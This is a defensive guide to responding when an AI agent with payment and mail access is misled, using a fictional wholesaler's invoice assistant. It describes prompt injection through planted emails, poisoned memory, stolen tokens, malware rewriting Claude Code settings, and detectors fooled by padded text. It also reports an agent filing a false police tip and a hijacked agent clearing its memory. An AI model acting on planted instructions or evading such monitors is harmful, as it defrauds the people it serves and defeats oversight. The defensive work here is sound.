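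More people should be able to stop the assistant than to restart it, because pausing payments by mistake makes a few suppliers wait a day, while restarting too early may let an attack continue. The wholesaler could let the finance manager, the deputy or the security officer each revoke any permission without the others' approval, but require both the finance manager and the security officer to agree before restoring it. This rule would be dangerous for an agent that could cause harm by stopping suddenly, such as one that orders medicines for a hospital, unless staff could take over the work immediately.

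Responders may also want to leave an attacker alone for a while to learn more. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that a company's policy cover when to watch an attacker and when to intervene. If an attacker is diverting payments, each day of watching could cost the wholesaler $10,000, so its policy should be to intervene first.

The people involved also need to communicate where the assistant cannot read their messages. OWASP suggests a second channel outside the organisation's own systems, such as the messaging service Signal. If the wholesaler's staff discuss the incident in the accounts mailbox, a misled assistant could read their plans and send them to the attacker.

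### What the provider does and what remains with the customer

When a company runs an agent on its own systems, it controls the software, credentials and access rules, and the model provider only processes the text it receives. When the provider runs the agent, OpenAI makes the provider responsible for securing the service and keeping customers separate from one another. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what the agent may access and when it needs approval. The provider has to protect any credentials it stores, and the customer has to limit what those credentials permit.

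The Coalition for Secure AI divides the work similarly. Providers secure the model and its infrastructure, and customers control the application's context, filter its inputs and outputs, and detect incidents. Under both accounts, the customer makes most of the decisions about delegated access. This is convenient for providers, but it is also realistic, because the wholesaler's vendor cannot know which employees are allowed to pay which suppliers.

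The division is less clear in an emergency. If someone steals the tokens from the vendor on a Saturday night, the wholesaler may not be able to reach anyone there, so it should be able to revoke the tokens at the payment service and the database without the vendor's help. If the fault is inside the product, as it was with EchoLeak, the customer may have no such option. The plan may then be limited to switching off the product or disconnecting it from sensitive data until the vendor fixes the fault.

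Contracts can remove some of the uncertainty. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that they define the role of each party in an incident, including model providers and cloud services. OWASP suggests that large organisations agree in advance with cloud providers on how to isolate a model quickly, and that contracts require AI suppliers to report breaches. The wholesaler's contract should set a deadline for that report and include a telephone number that someone answers at weekends.

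### Conditions for launch

Brennen, who works for In-Q-Tel, an investor in technology for US intelligence agencies, says that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan sets out what to do with the system during an incident. OpenAI asks for three things for each agent in production: who responds, how to stop unsafe work, and what has to happen before work resumes. The wholesaler could turn this advice into conditions that someone can test:

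- The finance manager and the deputy have both paused payments themselves, using their own logins.
- The security officer has revoked every token in the inventory and confirmed that the old one no longer works.
- The payment service has refused a test payment above the daily limit and another to an unconfirmed account.
- The finance director has signed a statement of the worst completed loss.
- Staff have processed a full day's invoices without the assistant.

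The last condition makes the others more credible, because a manager with no other way to pay suppliers will be reluctant to use the switch.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases, giving them more access and autonomy in each phase. In its first month, the wholesaler's assistant could prepare payments for an employee to release. In its second month, it could pay invoices of up to $200 without approval, with a daily limit of $1,000, so it could pay at most $5,000 before a Friday check. The $2,000 limit would follow only if those months went well. The agencies advise reducing an agent's autonomy after failures.

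A first month without errors is weak evidence that the assistant can resist an attack. If an employee reviews 300 proposed payments and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the 3/N rule. That figure applies only to ordinary invoices. The month's mail may not have contained any skilled attacks, so the wholesaler has to send its own test attacks before raising the limit.

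OpenAI proposes a similar review before a company expands what an agent can access or do. The company should first write down credible ways the agent could fail or be abused, the inputs that can influence it and the actions that need approval. A new tool, data source or level of autonomy should trigger another review, as should a change to an approved connector. PromptArmor found that connectors change often, so reviewing every change could take a lot of work. A company can reduce this work by blocking new functions by default and reviewing only those it wants to use.

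### Rehearsals

OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI both recommend tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through their response to a hypothetical incident. These exercises can expose confusion about who makes decisions, but they cannot test whether a switch works, so the coalition also recommends technical drills that test containment and recovery and measure response times. OpenAI recommends drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool or connection and for an attempt to send out sensitive data.

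For the wholesaler, a drill could start at 2.45 p.m. with an email asking the assistant to change the bank details of a dummy supplier, followed by a small invoice. Any payment would go to an account the wholesaler owns, so no money can be lost. An observer records when the warning appears, when someone makes a decision and when payments stop. If it takes 40 minutes to reach the finance manager and five more to pause payments, the wholesaler has missed its 30-minute limit. A better detector would not have prevented this, but allowing the deputy to act without first trying the manager probably would have.

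The drill should end with staff trying to use the permission they believe they have revoked. Cline's developers could have discovered this way that they had deleted the wrong token, which a tabletop discussion would not have revealed. The wholesaler should also check whether any payment was already queued, since OpenAI warns that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

### How prepared organisations are

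These guides contain few good figures on readiness. OWASP cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. The survey is more than a year old, and the figure covers security work in general. An organisation could be counted among them without having a response plan for its agents or knowing how to revoke their tokens.

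In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) draws on the experience of the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents. The customers who respond fastest when AI systems are involved have better preparation, rather than more tools or larger teams, in three areas: managing the identities that software uses, collecting records in advance and planning containment decisions. This supports the inventory and the named decision-makers in the wholesaler's plan. But the pattern comes from customers who sought Amazon's help, and well-prepared companies may also be better run in other ways. A fast response may also do little to reduce the loss if the data left in the first email.

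Neither the Five Eyes agencies nor OpenAI cites any study showing that organisations with such plans suffer smaller losses, and OWASP's guide relies on an expert panel's judgement. The case for planning therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on incidents such as Cline, where a specific preparation would have helped. The case is stronger for measures a company can test, such as whether a payment limit holds or a revoked token fails. The company has no comparable test of whether quarterly exercises are better than annual ones, or whether a 15-minute target is worth the cost of having someone on call all night.

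## Records and warning signs needed to detect misuse

Suppose the wholesaler's payment service accepts a $1,900 payment from the invoice assistant. The token is valid, the amount is within the limit, and the supplier is on file. The supplier database recorded new bank details for that supplier six seconds earlier, saved with another valid token. The mail service recorded the assistant reading the day's email. Each event looks normal by itself. To detect the misuse, someone has to connect the employee's request, the text the assistant read, the tokens it used and the payment.

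### The minimum record for one action

The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve attributes that AI systems should log. The table compares that list with what the wholesaler would need to trace one use of a delegated permission.

| What to record | Example | Coalition's field |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, 2:02:19 p.m. | timestamp |
| Person | The accounts clerk who made the request | identity |
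| Agent | Invoice assistant, version 14 | identity |
| Task | "Process today's invoices" | prompt_text |
| Model | Its name and version | model_name/version |
| Retrieved sources | Three emails, with message numbers and senders | retrieved_docs |
| Tool and arguments | Change supplier 412's account to the one ending 7731 | tool_calls |
| Credential | The database token's reference number, never the token itself | None |
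| Result | Change accepted | None |
| Trace number | 8841, shared by every step of the task | trace_id/session_id |

The coalition's identity field can hold a person or a machine. Records of delegated access need both, because the assistant acts for the clerk but uses its own token. The list has no field for the credential, although elsewhere in its framework the coalition recommends logging authentication events. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds the result of each tool call, the amount of data returned and whether a person approved the call. It also recommends logging changes to permissions and tools, since a widened permission may explain a payment made days later.

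The model's raw output is the most useful of the coalition's other five fields here. A model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators can't rely on rerunning the task to see what happened. Token counts, response times, confidence scores and measures of drift help detect overload or a deteriorating model, but they rarely show whose permission an attacker used.

The trace number also has to reach the mail, database and payment services. Otherwise investigators have to match events by time, which is easy with one payment an hour but unreliable with hundreds. A survey of agent records, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), reports that systems often record sources or tool calls, but that methods for connecting them remain fragmented.

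### A log with one missing link

This fictional log covers the Thursday payment. Every line has trace number 8841.

| Time (p.m.) | Step | Credential | Result | Source the assistant cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:02:10 | Clerk asks for today's invoices to be processed | Clerk's login | Task starts | None |
| 2:02:12 | Search mailbox | Mailbox token | Three emails: in-1, in-2, in-3 | Clerk's request |
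| 2:02:19 | Change supplier 412's bank account | Database token | Accepted | in-3 |
| 2:02:25 | Pay supplier 412 $1,900 | Payment token | Queued for 4 p.m. | in-2 |

The software gave the emails temporary labels during the task, but the log doesn't show which email each label refers to. The email labelled in-3 could have come from the supplier, the finance manager or a stranger. One more line in the log would identify it by recording that in-3 is message 5520, sent from an address that isn't in any supplier's record. Responders could then remove the email and find every other task in which the software read it. Without that line, they could search the mailbox for the new account number, but the search would fail if someone had deleted the email.

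*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim et al., 2026) tests what happens when investigators lack this link. The researchers gave two language models 64 cases from simulated banking tasks and asked which earlier record the agent had cited for a value such as an account number. In 28 cases, the answer depended on a table that matched labels to records. When the researchers withheld the table, the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those guesses were right. With the table, it gave a correct and supported answer in 24.

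The lucky guesses are a problem because they look the same as findings. About one guess in seven was wrong, and a company that acted on a wrong guess might block a genuine supplier and leave the hostile email in place.

The correct procedure is simple enough for ordinary code. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the labels the agent cited, and m(b) the record that label b refers to. The citations that the evidence supports are

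J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

If H contains any records and the agent cited any labels, no one can work out J without m. A program that applied this rule answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, in all 64 cases. Even a complete log shows only that the agent cited a record containing the account number, not that the record caused the payment or that its author meant harm.

### Microsoft's order of inquiry

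In June 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for investigating misuse of Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. Investigators first establish scope (who used the system, when, and through which service). They then examine context (which files and other resources the system accessed, and whether that fits the person's normal work). They assess signals, such as an alert about a possible prompt injection, only after these two steps.

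This order helps keep investigators from treating an alert as a conclusion. According to TechInformed, the playbook describes a jailbreak flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. It suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but warns that a heavy user or an automated workflow can produce the same pattern.

The playbook also connects events that happen close together. If an Azure AI model's response contained a credential, investigators check whether anyone listed keys or changed a deployment within an hour. A match suggests that an attacker has gone further. Even without a match, the company has to replace the credential, because someone may use it later.

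Copilot's audit records consist mainly of metadata. According to Microsoft, they include the user, the time, the resources accessed and their sensitivity labels, the agent and its version, the model and any plugins. The records identify each prompt and response by number but omit the text, which investigators have to find with separate tools.

In the earlier case of the overshared salary list, the metadata could show that Copilot opened the file for an engineer, but not whether the engineer had asked about salaries or whether the answer included them. Each resource also has a flag for a detected injection, but an email that gets past the classifier, as EchoLeak's did, would presumably not be flagged.

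Misuse can occur without appearing in the metadata. Until August 2025, the patched Copilot flaw described earlier could leave a file out of the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, by the researcher who reported the flaw, says that users could trigger it by accident and that Microsoft had no plans to tell customers. A company investigating an older case therefore needs other evidence before it rules out access through Copilot.

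### When a log names the wrong person

Microsoft's method starts by identifying who used the system, which a shared identity can make impossible. Because the wholesaler's ten finance employees share one payment token, investigators can tell them apart only by using the assistant's own log, and only if each employee signs in. The playbook includes a search for agents that do not authenticate their users, because investigators may be unable to link those agents' actions to a person.

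When an agent runs on its builder's login, the service logs the builder as the user, even if someone else made the request. An investigator who trusted that log could question the builder while the person responsible kept using the agent. The remedy is to record the requester and the agent separately and send both identities with every tool call.

### Warning signs for each pattern

Most useful warning signs combine at least two records. For example, emailing a new address and reading a stranger's message are each ordinary, but an email to a new address just after the assistant has read a stranger's message deserves a check. The signs below follow from how the attacks work, and most also have harmless explanations.

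| Pattern | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | A new recipient or payee soon after the assistant reads outside mail | A first reply to a new customer |
| Overreach | Records that the user could not open directly, or a run of consecutive record numbers | An employee covering for a colleague |
| Snooping by an authorised user | Unusual bulk reading, or files unrelated to the person's work | An audit or a new project |
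| Impersonation | New contact details followed by a password reset | An owner who has lost access |
| Forged approval | Approvals that arrive within seconds, or from the same connection as the request | An employee clicking through familiar prompts |
| Poisoned memory | A note saved while reading outside content, then an address or account that appears nowhere in the current task | A contact who really has moved |
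| Lost scope between agents | A payment or change in a task that began as read-only | A user who added a request later |
| Stolen token | Use from an unfamiliar network, or a service call with no matching tool call in the agent's log | A supplier that has moved its servers |
| Rewritten agent | A new tool or instruction, followed by unfamiliar actions | A planned update |

If the payment service receives a payment request with no matching tool call in the assistant's log, that is an especially good sign of a stolen token. Either the log is incomplete or someone else has the token. An investigator who looked only at the assistant's log would find nothing wrong.

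### How many alerts are real

Some companies also use detectors that read an agent's finished runs and flag those that look hijacked. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In real use the share is likely to be far smaller, which changes what an alert means. If π is the share of runs that are hijacked, R the share of hijacked runs the detector catches and F the share of harmless runs it flags, the proportion of alerts that are real is

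precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

One of their detectors, a simple statistical model, ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it caught 77.1% of hijacked runs and flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 runs were hijacked, it would catch about 15 and raise about 188 false alarms, or 12.2 for each hijacked run it caught. If only one run in 1,000 were hijacked, about one alert in 250 would be a real attack.

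Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions to check whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They ran it with two models on two collections of agent runs, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. The last column is based on an assumed hijacking rate of 2% of runs.

| Detector | Collection | Hijacked runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Alerts that are real |
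|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

With Sonnet 5.5, one in three of the same monitor's alerts was real on one collection, and about one in 19 was real on the other. A company can't tell in advance which result its own traffic will resemble, so it should measure false alarms on that traffic before relying on the alerts.

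Detectors trained on one dataset can fail on another. *DriftNet* (2026) reports 12 missed attacks and 14 false alarms in 1,722 AgentDrift runs. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt its design and trained it on AgentDrift, but it did no better than chance on AgentDojo. They suspect that such detectors learn how the test data was written rather than how a hijacked agent behaves. Attackers may also be able to exploit these shortcuts. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut a simple model's detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3%, although the researchers did not check whether the longer text would still fool an agent.

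Filters that screen text before the agent reads it have similar trouble. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on harmless tool results and found false-alarm rates from zero to over 90%. One filter, PIGuard, flagged a message that said only that a password had been updated. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in a benchmark whose examples were in its training data, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. The best filter, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and every injection in another set of agent tasks. These tests used only fixed attacks.

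Checking a detector's alerts against a record of what the agent did can make the number of alerts manageable. Suppose the wholesaler reviews an alert only if the assistant also paid a new account or wrote to a new address, and 5% of harmless runs include such an action. If false alarms are no more common in those runs than in other harmless runs, the 188 false alarms fall to about nine. All 15 real alerts remain if every attack involves such an action. The rule would miss an attack that leaks data another way, such as through an image address, so those channels would need their own checks or blocks.

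### Outside attack, user abuse or the agent's own mistake

Investigators can compare a suspicious action with the user's request. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on three points: the action, its target and any limits on it. If a clerk asks an assistant to process invoices, paying a supplier's invoice fits the request. Changing a supplier's bank details is a different action, paying someone who sent no invoice is the wrong target, and paying an invoice twice breaks a limit.

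If the action differs from what the user requested and an outsider's text contains the instruction or the new account number, the likely cause is an outside attack. If the user requested the action without having the right to it, the cause is overreach. A user can also supply the hostile document, as Quarkslab's patient did, so investigators have to find out who supplied it. An impostor's request will appear under the victim's name, so the device and network address are worth checking.

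If neither the request nor any source explains the action, the agent may have made a mistake, such as confusing two supplier numbers. This is the weakest of the conclusions, because a missing record would also leave the action unexplained. In nine of *DriftNet*'s 12 missed attacks, the step marked as the injection point contained no readable instruction. A false note saved weeks earlier would also look like the assistant's own knowledge, so investigators have to trace the note to the task that created it. If the evidence doesn't establish the cause, the report should list it as "unresolved".

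*AgentTracer* automates much of this work. In one example, a coding agent reads a web page with a planted instruction, registers an attacker's key for a code repository and later clears its working memory. An auditor notices the cleared memory, and the trace leads back to the key, which would otherwise keep giving the attacker access. In tests that mixed attack logs with 9,000 ordinary tool calls, the system identified in 94.17% of cases where the planted text had entered. Someone must first find a suspicious action, and the system relies on records of the model's reasoning and on logs that the attacker could not alter.

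The first response often does not depend on the cause. If the wholesaler discovers the Thursday payment at 3 p.m., it should cancel the payment before the 4 p.m. batch, whether the cause was a stranger, the clerk or a model error. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping ongoing harm first, using reversible steps. The cause matters more for the next steps, since the company may need to remove a stranger's email or suspend a dishonest clerk, and the wrong choice would not stop the misuse.

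### What to keep, and for how long

Misuse can go unnoticed for a long time, even at a company that builds the models. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company's own agent took this action unintentionally, with no known attacker. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had those records to investigate.

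Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, though this varies with the customer's licence and settings. A reasonable minimum retention period is the longest gap between checks plus the time an investigation takes. Employee fraud at the wholesaler could run for 13 weeks before an audit. If the investigation took another month, the wholesaler would need to keep its records for at least four months.

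Keeping the full text of every prompt and response for that long would make investigations much easier, but it would also put salaries, health details and pasted passwords in one searchable place. The attackers who stole data through Drift searched it for such secrets, and a store of prompts would be just as attractive. Employees may also object to a permanent record of everything they ask an assistant. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that monitoring prompts and responses can be expensive, and Microsoft charges separately for audit records of other companies' AI applications.

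The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests two compromises, one of which is to remove personal details and secrets from the text before storing it. This can also remove the evidence, because the new account number connects the email to the payment. Replacing each account number with its own code, used wherever that number appears, would preserve the connection.

The other compromise is to store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. Investigators who still have a suspicious email can use its hash to confirm that the assistant read that exact message. But they can't recover a deleted email from its hash, and changing a single character of the text produces a different hash. Hashes also do little to keep short, predictable prompts private, since anyone with access to the log can hash likely questions and compare the results.

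The wholesaler could sensibly keep the minimum record for every action, storing the clerk's request as a reference number instead of text. It would keep full text only for tasks that read outside content or changed something, and store that text separately where few people can open it. This would leave less evidence about an employee who only reads records, but the metadata would still show which records the assistant opened for that person.

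Neither the assistant nor anyone who controls it should be able to edit or delete these logs. Investigators should also be careful when asking a language model to summarise them, because the logs may contain the planted instruction that misled the assistant. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends running such tools in an isolated environment, and the wholesaler should give them no permission to send email or make payments.

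## Stopping an incident, repairing the damage and reporting it

At 3 p.m. on the Thursday of the suspicious $1,900 payment, the wholesaler's finance manager notices the change to supplier 412's bank details. The cause is still unknown, but the batch leaves at 4 p.m. If an agent may have been misled, this order usually limits the damage best:

1. Halt pending tool calls. The manager cancels the unsent batch and pauses the assistant. This comes first because a queued payment will go out at 4 p.m. whatever happens to the assistant's tokens.
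2. Block outward channels. Staff can correct a bank account number later, but they can't take back an email. The security officer blocks the assistant's outgoing mail before checking what it has already sent.
3. Revoke credentials. Pausing the assistant does nothing to stop a person who has copied its tokens. The officer revokes the mailbox, database and payment tokens, along with any refresh tokens that could replace them.
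4. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs. A sub-agent may have its own token, and a job set for midnight could restart the assistant with a false note still in its memory.
5. Preserve context and memory. Someone copies the conversation, the assistant's notes and its settings before anyone clears or reinstalls anything.
6. Investigate.

Two people can do several of these steps at once, and the order depends on the incident. If an attacker is using a copied token, responders revoke it first.

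OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue. This makes sense for a company with hundreds of agents and good records of what each one did. The wholesaler doesn't yet know which of its three tokens is involved, and a broad stop would delay some payments by only a day, so it should revoke all three and restore the harmless ones later. To check whether the stop was broad enough, it can use OpenAI's severity criteria, which cover what changed, what is still active, and whether other deployments may be exposed.

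### When saving evidence first costs too much

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making "forensic copies before containment", but Microsoft, in a post on AI incidents, recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. The coalition has good reason to put copying first, because some of its containment steps destroy evidence. For an assistant with memory, it recommends resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which could erase the only copy of the text that misled the assistant.

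Copying takes time, though. Suppose a planted instruction has the assistant emailing out supplier records one at a time, 30 a minute, and a full copy of its context, memory and logs takes ten minutes. Another 300 records would leave during the copying. At the wholesaler's estimate of $150 per supplier, that would cost $45,000, and few investigations are worth so much. Copying first makes sense only if

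h × t < q × V

where h is the harm per minute, t the minutes the copy takes, q the chance that containment would destroy the evidence, and V the value of that evidence.

Nobody will calculate this during an emergency, but the formula makes the easy cases clear. If staff find a false note in an agent that runs only at night, h is zero during the day, and they can copy everything before changing anything. If the containment step leaves the evidence intact, q is zero and there is no reason to wait. Blocking outgoing mail and revoking a token, for example, don't change the assistant's context or notes.

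The company can therefore avoid most of the conflict by separating the steps that stop harm from those that clean up. Resetting memory can wait until the copy is made, because an assistant with no working token and no outgoing mail can do little harm with a false note. The hard case is a product whose only off switch also deletes the session. If money or data is leaving, the company should use the switch anyway and accept that it will have less evidence to investigate.

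### Why a revoked token may still work

Some services check with the issuer that a token is still valid each time someone uses it. Others save time by checking only the token's digital signature and the expiry time written inside it. These services may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, because revoking a token doesn't change anything in it.

OpenAI warns that terminating an agent's task might not invalidate a token already issued to another service. A credential broker can refuse to issue new tokens, but responders still have to deal with existing ones.

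Suppose an access token has 48 minutes left when the security officer revokes it, and an agent is using it to make 30 calls a minute. If w is the number of minutes for which the service will still accept the token and r is the number of calls per minute, the number of calls still possible is

N = r × w = 30 × 48 = 1,440

The table shows how this number changes with the design of the service. All the figures are illustrative.

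| How the service treats tokens | Longest delay after revocation | Calls still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the expiry time; 48 minutes remain | 48 minutes | 1,440 |
| Checks only the expiry time; tokens last 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 300 |
| Asks the issuer every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 150 |
| Asks the issuer at every call | Almost none | Almost none |

Shorter tokens help only if the company also revokes the refresh token.

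If the assistant was making the calls, pausing it stops them at once, even though the token remains valid. The full 1,440 calls are a risk if a thief has the token or a forgotten sub-agent is still running, and a thief may work much faster than 30 calls a minute. The number of calls is a poor guide to the harm, since one call could export all 800 supplier records while a thousand others only repeat a search.

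During those 48 minutes, the company needs a control that doesn't depend on the token. It might suspend the assistant's account at the database, if the database checks the account's current rights at each call. It could also block the network address or take the tool offline for everyone. The payment service's own limit of $10,000 a day would still hold. Without such a control, a company's software may be unable to meet a promise to contain a stolen token within 15 minutes.

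### A sample playbook and its missing steps

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes a sample playbook for prompt injection, written in a format called CACAO that lets security software carry out a response step by step. It begins with a scan of user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends. If it finds an injection, the response depends on where the text was:

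| Location of the injected text | Response | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's input | Suspend the session and have a person review the prompts | Valid tokens and any work passed to another agent |
| A retrieved document or web page | Filter or remove the content, or rank it lower in search results | The running agent, its tokens and its notes |
| The agent's configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review | Valid tokens and running sub-agents |

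All three branches then alert the security team and log the incident, but none includes a step for revoking tokens or undoing completed actions.

In the wholesaler's case, the injected text was in an email, so the software would follow the document branch. It would remove the email from the assistant's search results and alert the security team. This would prevent the email from causing another injection, but supplier 412 would still have the wrong bank account, and the payment would go out at 4 p.m. unless someone on the team thought to cancel it.

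The coalition's general advice elsewhere in the framework includes revoking leaked keys during the response, and its summary lists rotating keys and tokens under eradication and recovery, after containment. A team that loaded only the playbook into its software would miss this advice.

The playbook's opening scan is a weakness too. EchoLeak's email got past a trained classifier, and a search for known templates would probably have missed it. A company should also be able to start the playbook when it sees a suspicious effect, such as a changed bank account followed by a payment, even if no scan has found an injection.

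The playbook is a sample and needs adapting before any software runs it. It uses "decision" as a step type and "incident-response" as a playbook type, but neither appears in the framework's lists of the types CACAO allows. The wholesaler could add three steps before the branches: cancel queued actions, revoke the tokens and list everything the agent did after it read the suspicious text. It could also add a step after the branches that assigns a person to reverse or compensate for each completed action.

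### Effects that can and cannot be undone

By 3:20 p.m. the wholesaler has stopped the assistant. The task log shows the staff what the assistant did, and each action needs a different repair.

| Effect | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | Restore the old number and confirm it by phone | Earlier payments to the wrong account |
| Queued payment | Cancel it before 4 p.m. | Nothing |
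| Completed payment | Ask the bank to recall it | The loss, if the money has moved on |
| New login or wider permission | Remove it and check how it was used | Changes made through it |
| Emailed password or key | Replace it | Anything the recipient did before the change |
| Emailed supplier records | None; warn the suppliers | The recipient's copy |

Restoring the entire database to its state at 2 p.m. would be quicker than reversing individual changes, but it would also erase an hour of other people's legitimate work. Reversing individual changes depends on good records. Someone also has to look for later actions that relied on the false information. If a clerk sent the supplier a statement using the new account number, that statement has to be corrected separately.

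A person or a separate program should make these repairs with credentials the assistant never had. Backups need the same separation. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) examines attacks in which a hidden instruction has no effect until a later message activates it. If a misled agent can also change the backups or recovery settings, restoring a backup may fail or bring the instruction back. Matsuoka found no public case of the complete attack, from a dormant instruction to destruction across many agents, but keeping backups separate also applies to simpler incidents.

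### Cleaning memory, documents and settings

Deleting the hostile email isn't enough if the assistant has saved its contents or an attacker has changed the assistant's settings. Matsuoka lists the places where an instruction can persist and the repair for each:

| Where it persists | Repair |
|---|---|
| Current conversation | Clear it and quarantine the email or page it came from |
| Saved notes and document stores | Rebuild them from records of known origin |
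| Standing instructions and startup files | Restore a signed copy kept where the agent cannot edit it |
| Plugins and other extensions | Remove them, rebuild the software and replace every credential they could reach |
| The model itself | Replace it with a known good version |

Most companies rent their model and will rarely need to replace it. Replacing the model also would not remove a false note, because the new model would still read it.

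The coalition has a separate playbook for poisoned memory. The steps are to suspend access to the affected part, send analysts a copy, compare the suspicious entries with earlier harmless ones, and then delete or relabel them. This order is sensible because the analysts get their copy before anything is deleted. But deleting a single false note may leave others that the agent derived from it. For example, an agent that saved a false address for a colleague might also have written a summary of the colleague's move that doesn't mention the email the address came from.

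A backup is safe only if it predates the false note. If the note arrived on 3 March and staff discovered it on 20 March, the backup from 19 March contains it. The company would have to restore the backup from 2 March and then add back the legitimate notes from the following 18 days, checking the source of each. If the agent never recorded its sources, discarding all those notes may take less work than sorting them. Document stores and their search indexes need the same treatment, since an index may keep passages from deleted files.

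Settings files can be more dangerous than notes because software may execute them. In May 2026, an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on the npm registry. According to Matsuoka, the malware added a command to the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code that collected credentials again at the start of each session. The attack used ordinary code and didn't need to deceive a model.

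A company should revoke the old credentials immediately but wait to issue new ones until the infected computer is clean. A company that put new passwords on the computer before removing the command would have given the attacker those passwords at the next session.

Amazon followed a similar order in July 2025, after an attacker put a destructive instruction into an official release of its Amazon Q coding extension. The company revoked the build credential, removed the instruction and then published a clean version. If it had published before revoking the credential, the attacker could have tampered with the next release too. The attack did no known damage, because a syntax error kept the malicious code from running.

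The wholesaler also has to replace the assistant's tokens and any secret the assistant could have disclosed. That means searching the emails and records the assistant opened for passwords and keys. If the logs don't show what it opened, the safe assumption is that it disclosed everything it could read.

### Why one clean test proves little

After the repair, the security officer sends the hostile email to a test copy of the assistant, which ignores it. This is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the email had a 10% chance of succeeding before the repair, the assistant would pass a single test nine times out of ten even if the repair achieved nothing.

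To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the true failure rate is p, the officer needs n independent tests, where

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 29 tests for a failure rate of 10%, 149 for 2%, and 1,497 for 0.2%, which is the low end of the planning range for current models. The tests should also vary the wording, because an attacker will, and repeating one email 1,497 times would show only that that email no longer works.

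A repair in ordinary code needs far fewer tests than a better prompt or filter. If the database now rejects any change of bank details from the assistant's account, a few attempts through each route can show whether the rule works. This is a practical reason to prefer the code repair, regardless of which is stronger.

Microsoft also recommends sustained testing under varied conditions rather than a single test, because a model's behaviour varies. Its own incident response has three stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs and restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for related cases, which can number in the thousands, and extends the blocks. Later, it makes lasting changes to classifiers, models and systems. Each stage ends with a period of closer monitoring. Microsoft says that lists of blocked inputs will not work as a permanent solution, because attackers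 adapt.

### Returning permissions in stages

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria and approvals for each. The wholesaler could return the permissions in order of how much harm they allow:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read new mail and draft payments for an employee to release | No test attack changes a record or sends data out |
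| 2 | Update supplier records, except bank details | A week with no unexplained changes |
| 3 | Pay up to $200 to accounts confirmed by phone | Two weekly checks with no wrong payments |
| 4 | Pay up to $2,000 to confirmed accounts | Normal monitoring |

The assistant doesn't regain permission to change bank details at any stage, because the incident showed how much harm that permission can do and a clerk can confirm a new account by phone in a few minutes. Recovery is a good time to ask whether the assistant needs each of its other permissions, because it has been working without them and the staff know which ones they missed.

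The new tokens should have narrower scopes than the old ones. If the company restores the original setup, the same email will have the same chance of working again, though restoring it is faster and may be tempting when the company is losing money each hour. The coalition suggests a review within one or two weeks of resolution, covering the timeline, the cause and how well the response worked.

### Agents that respond to their own incidents

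All of this takes people minutes or hours, while an agent can act every few seconds. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that builds the response into the agent's loop. A developer writes rules with three parts: a *trigger* that names a tool, a *check* that describes an incident in plain English, and a *remediate* part that specifies the response.

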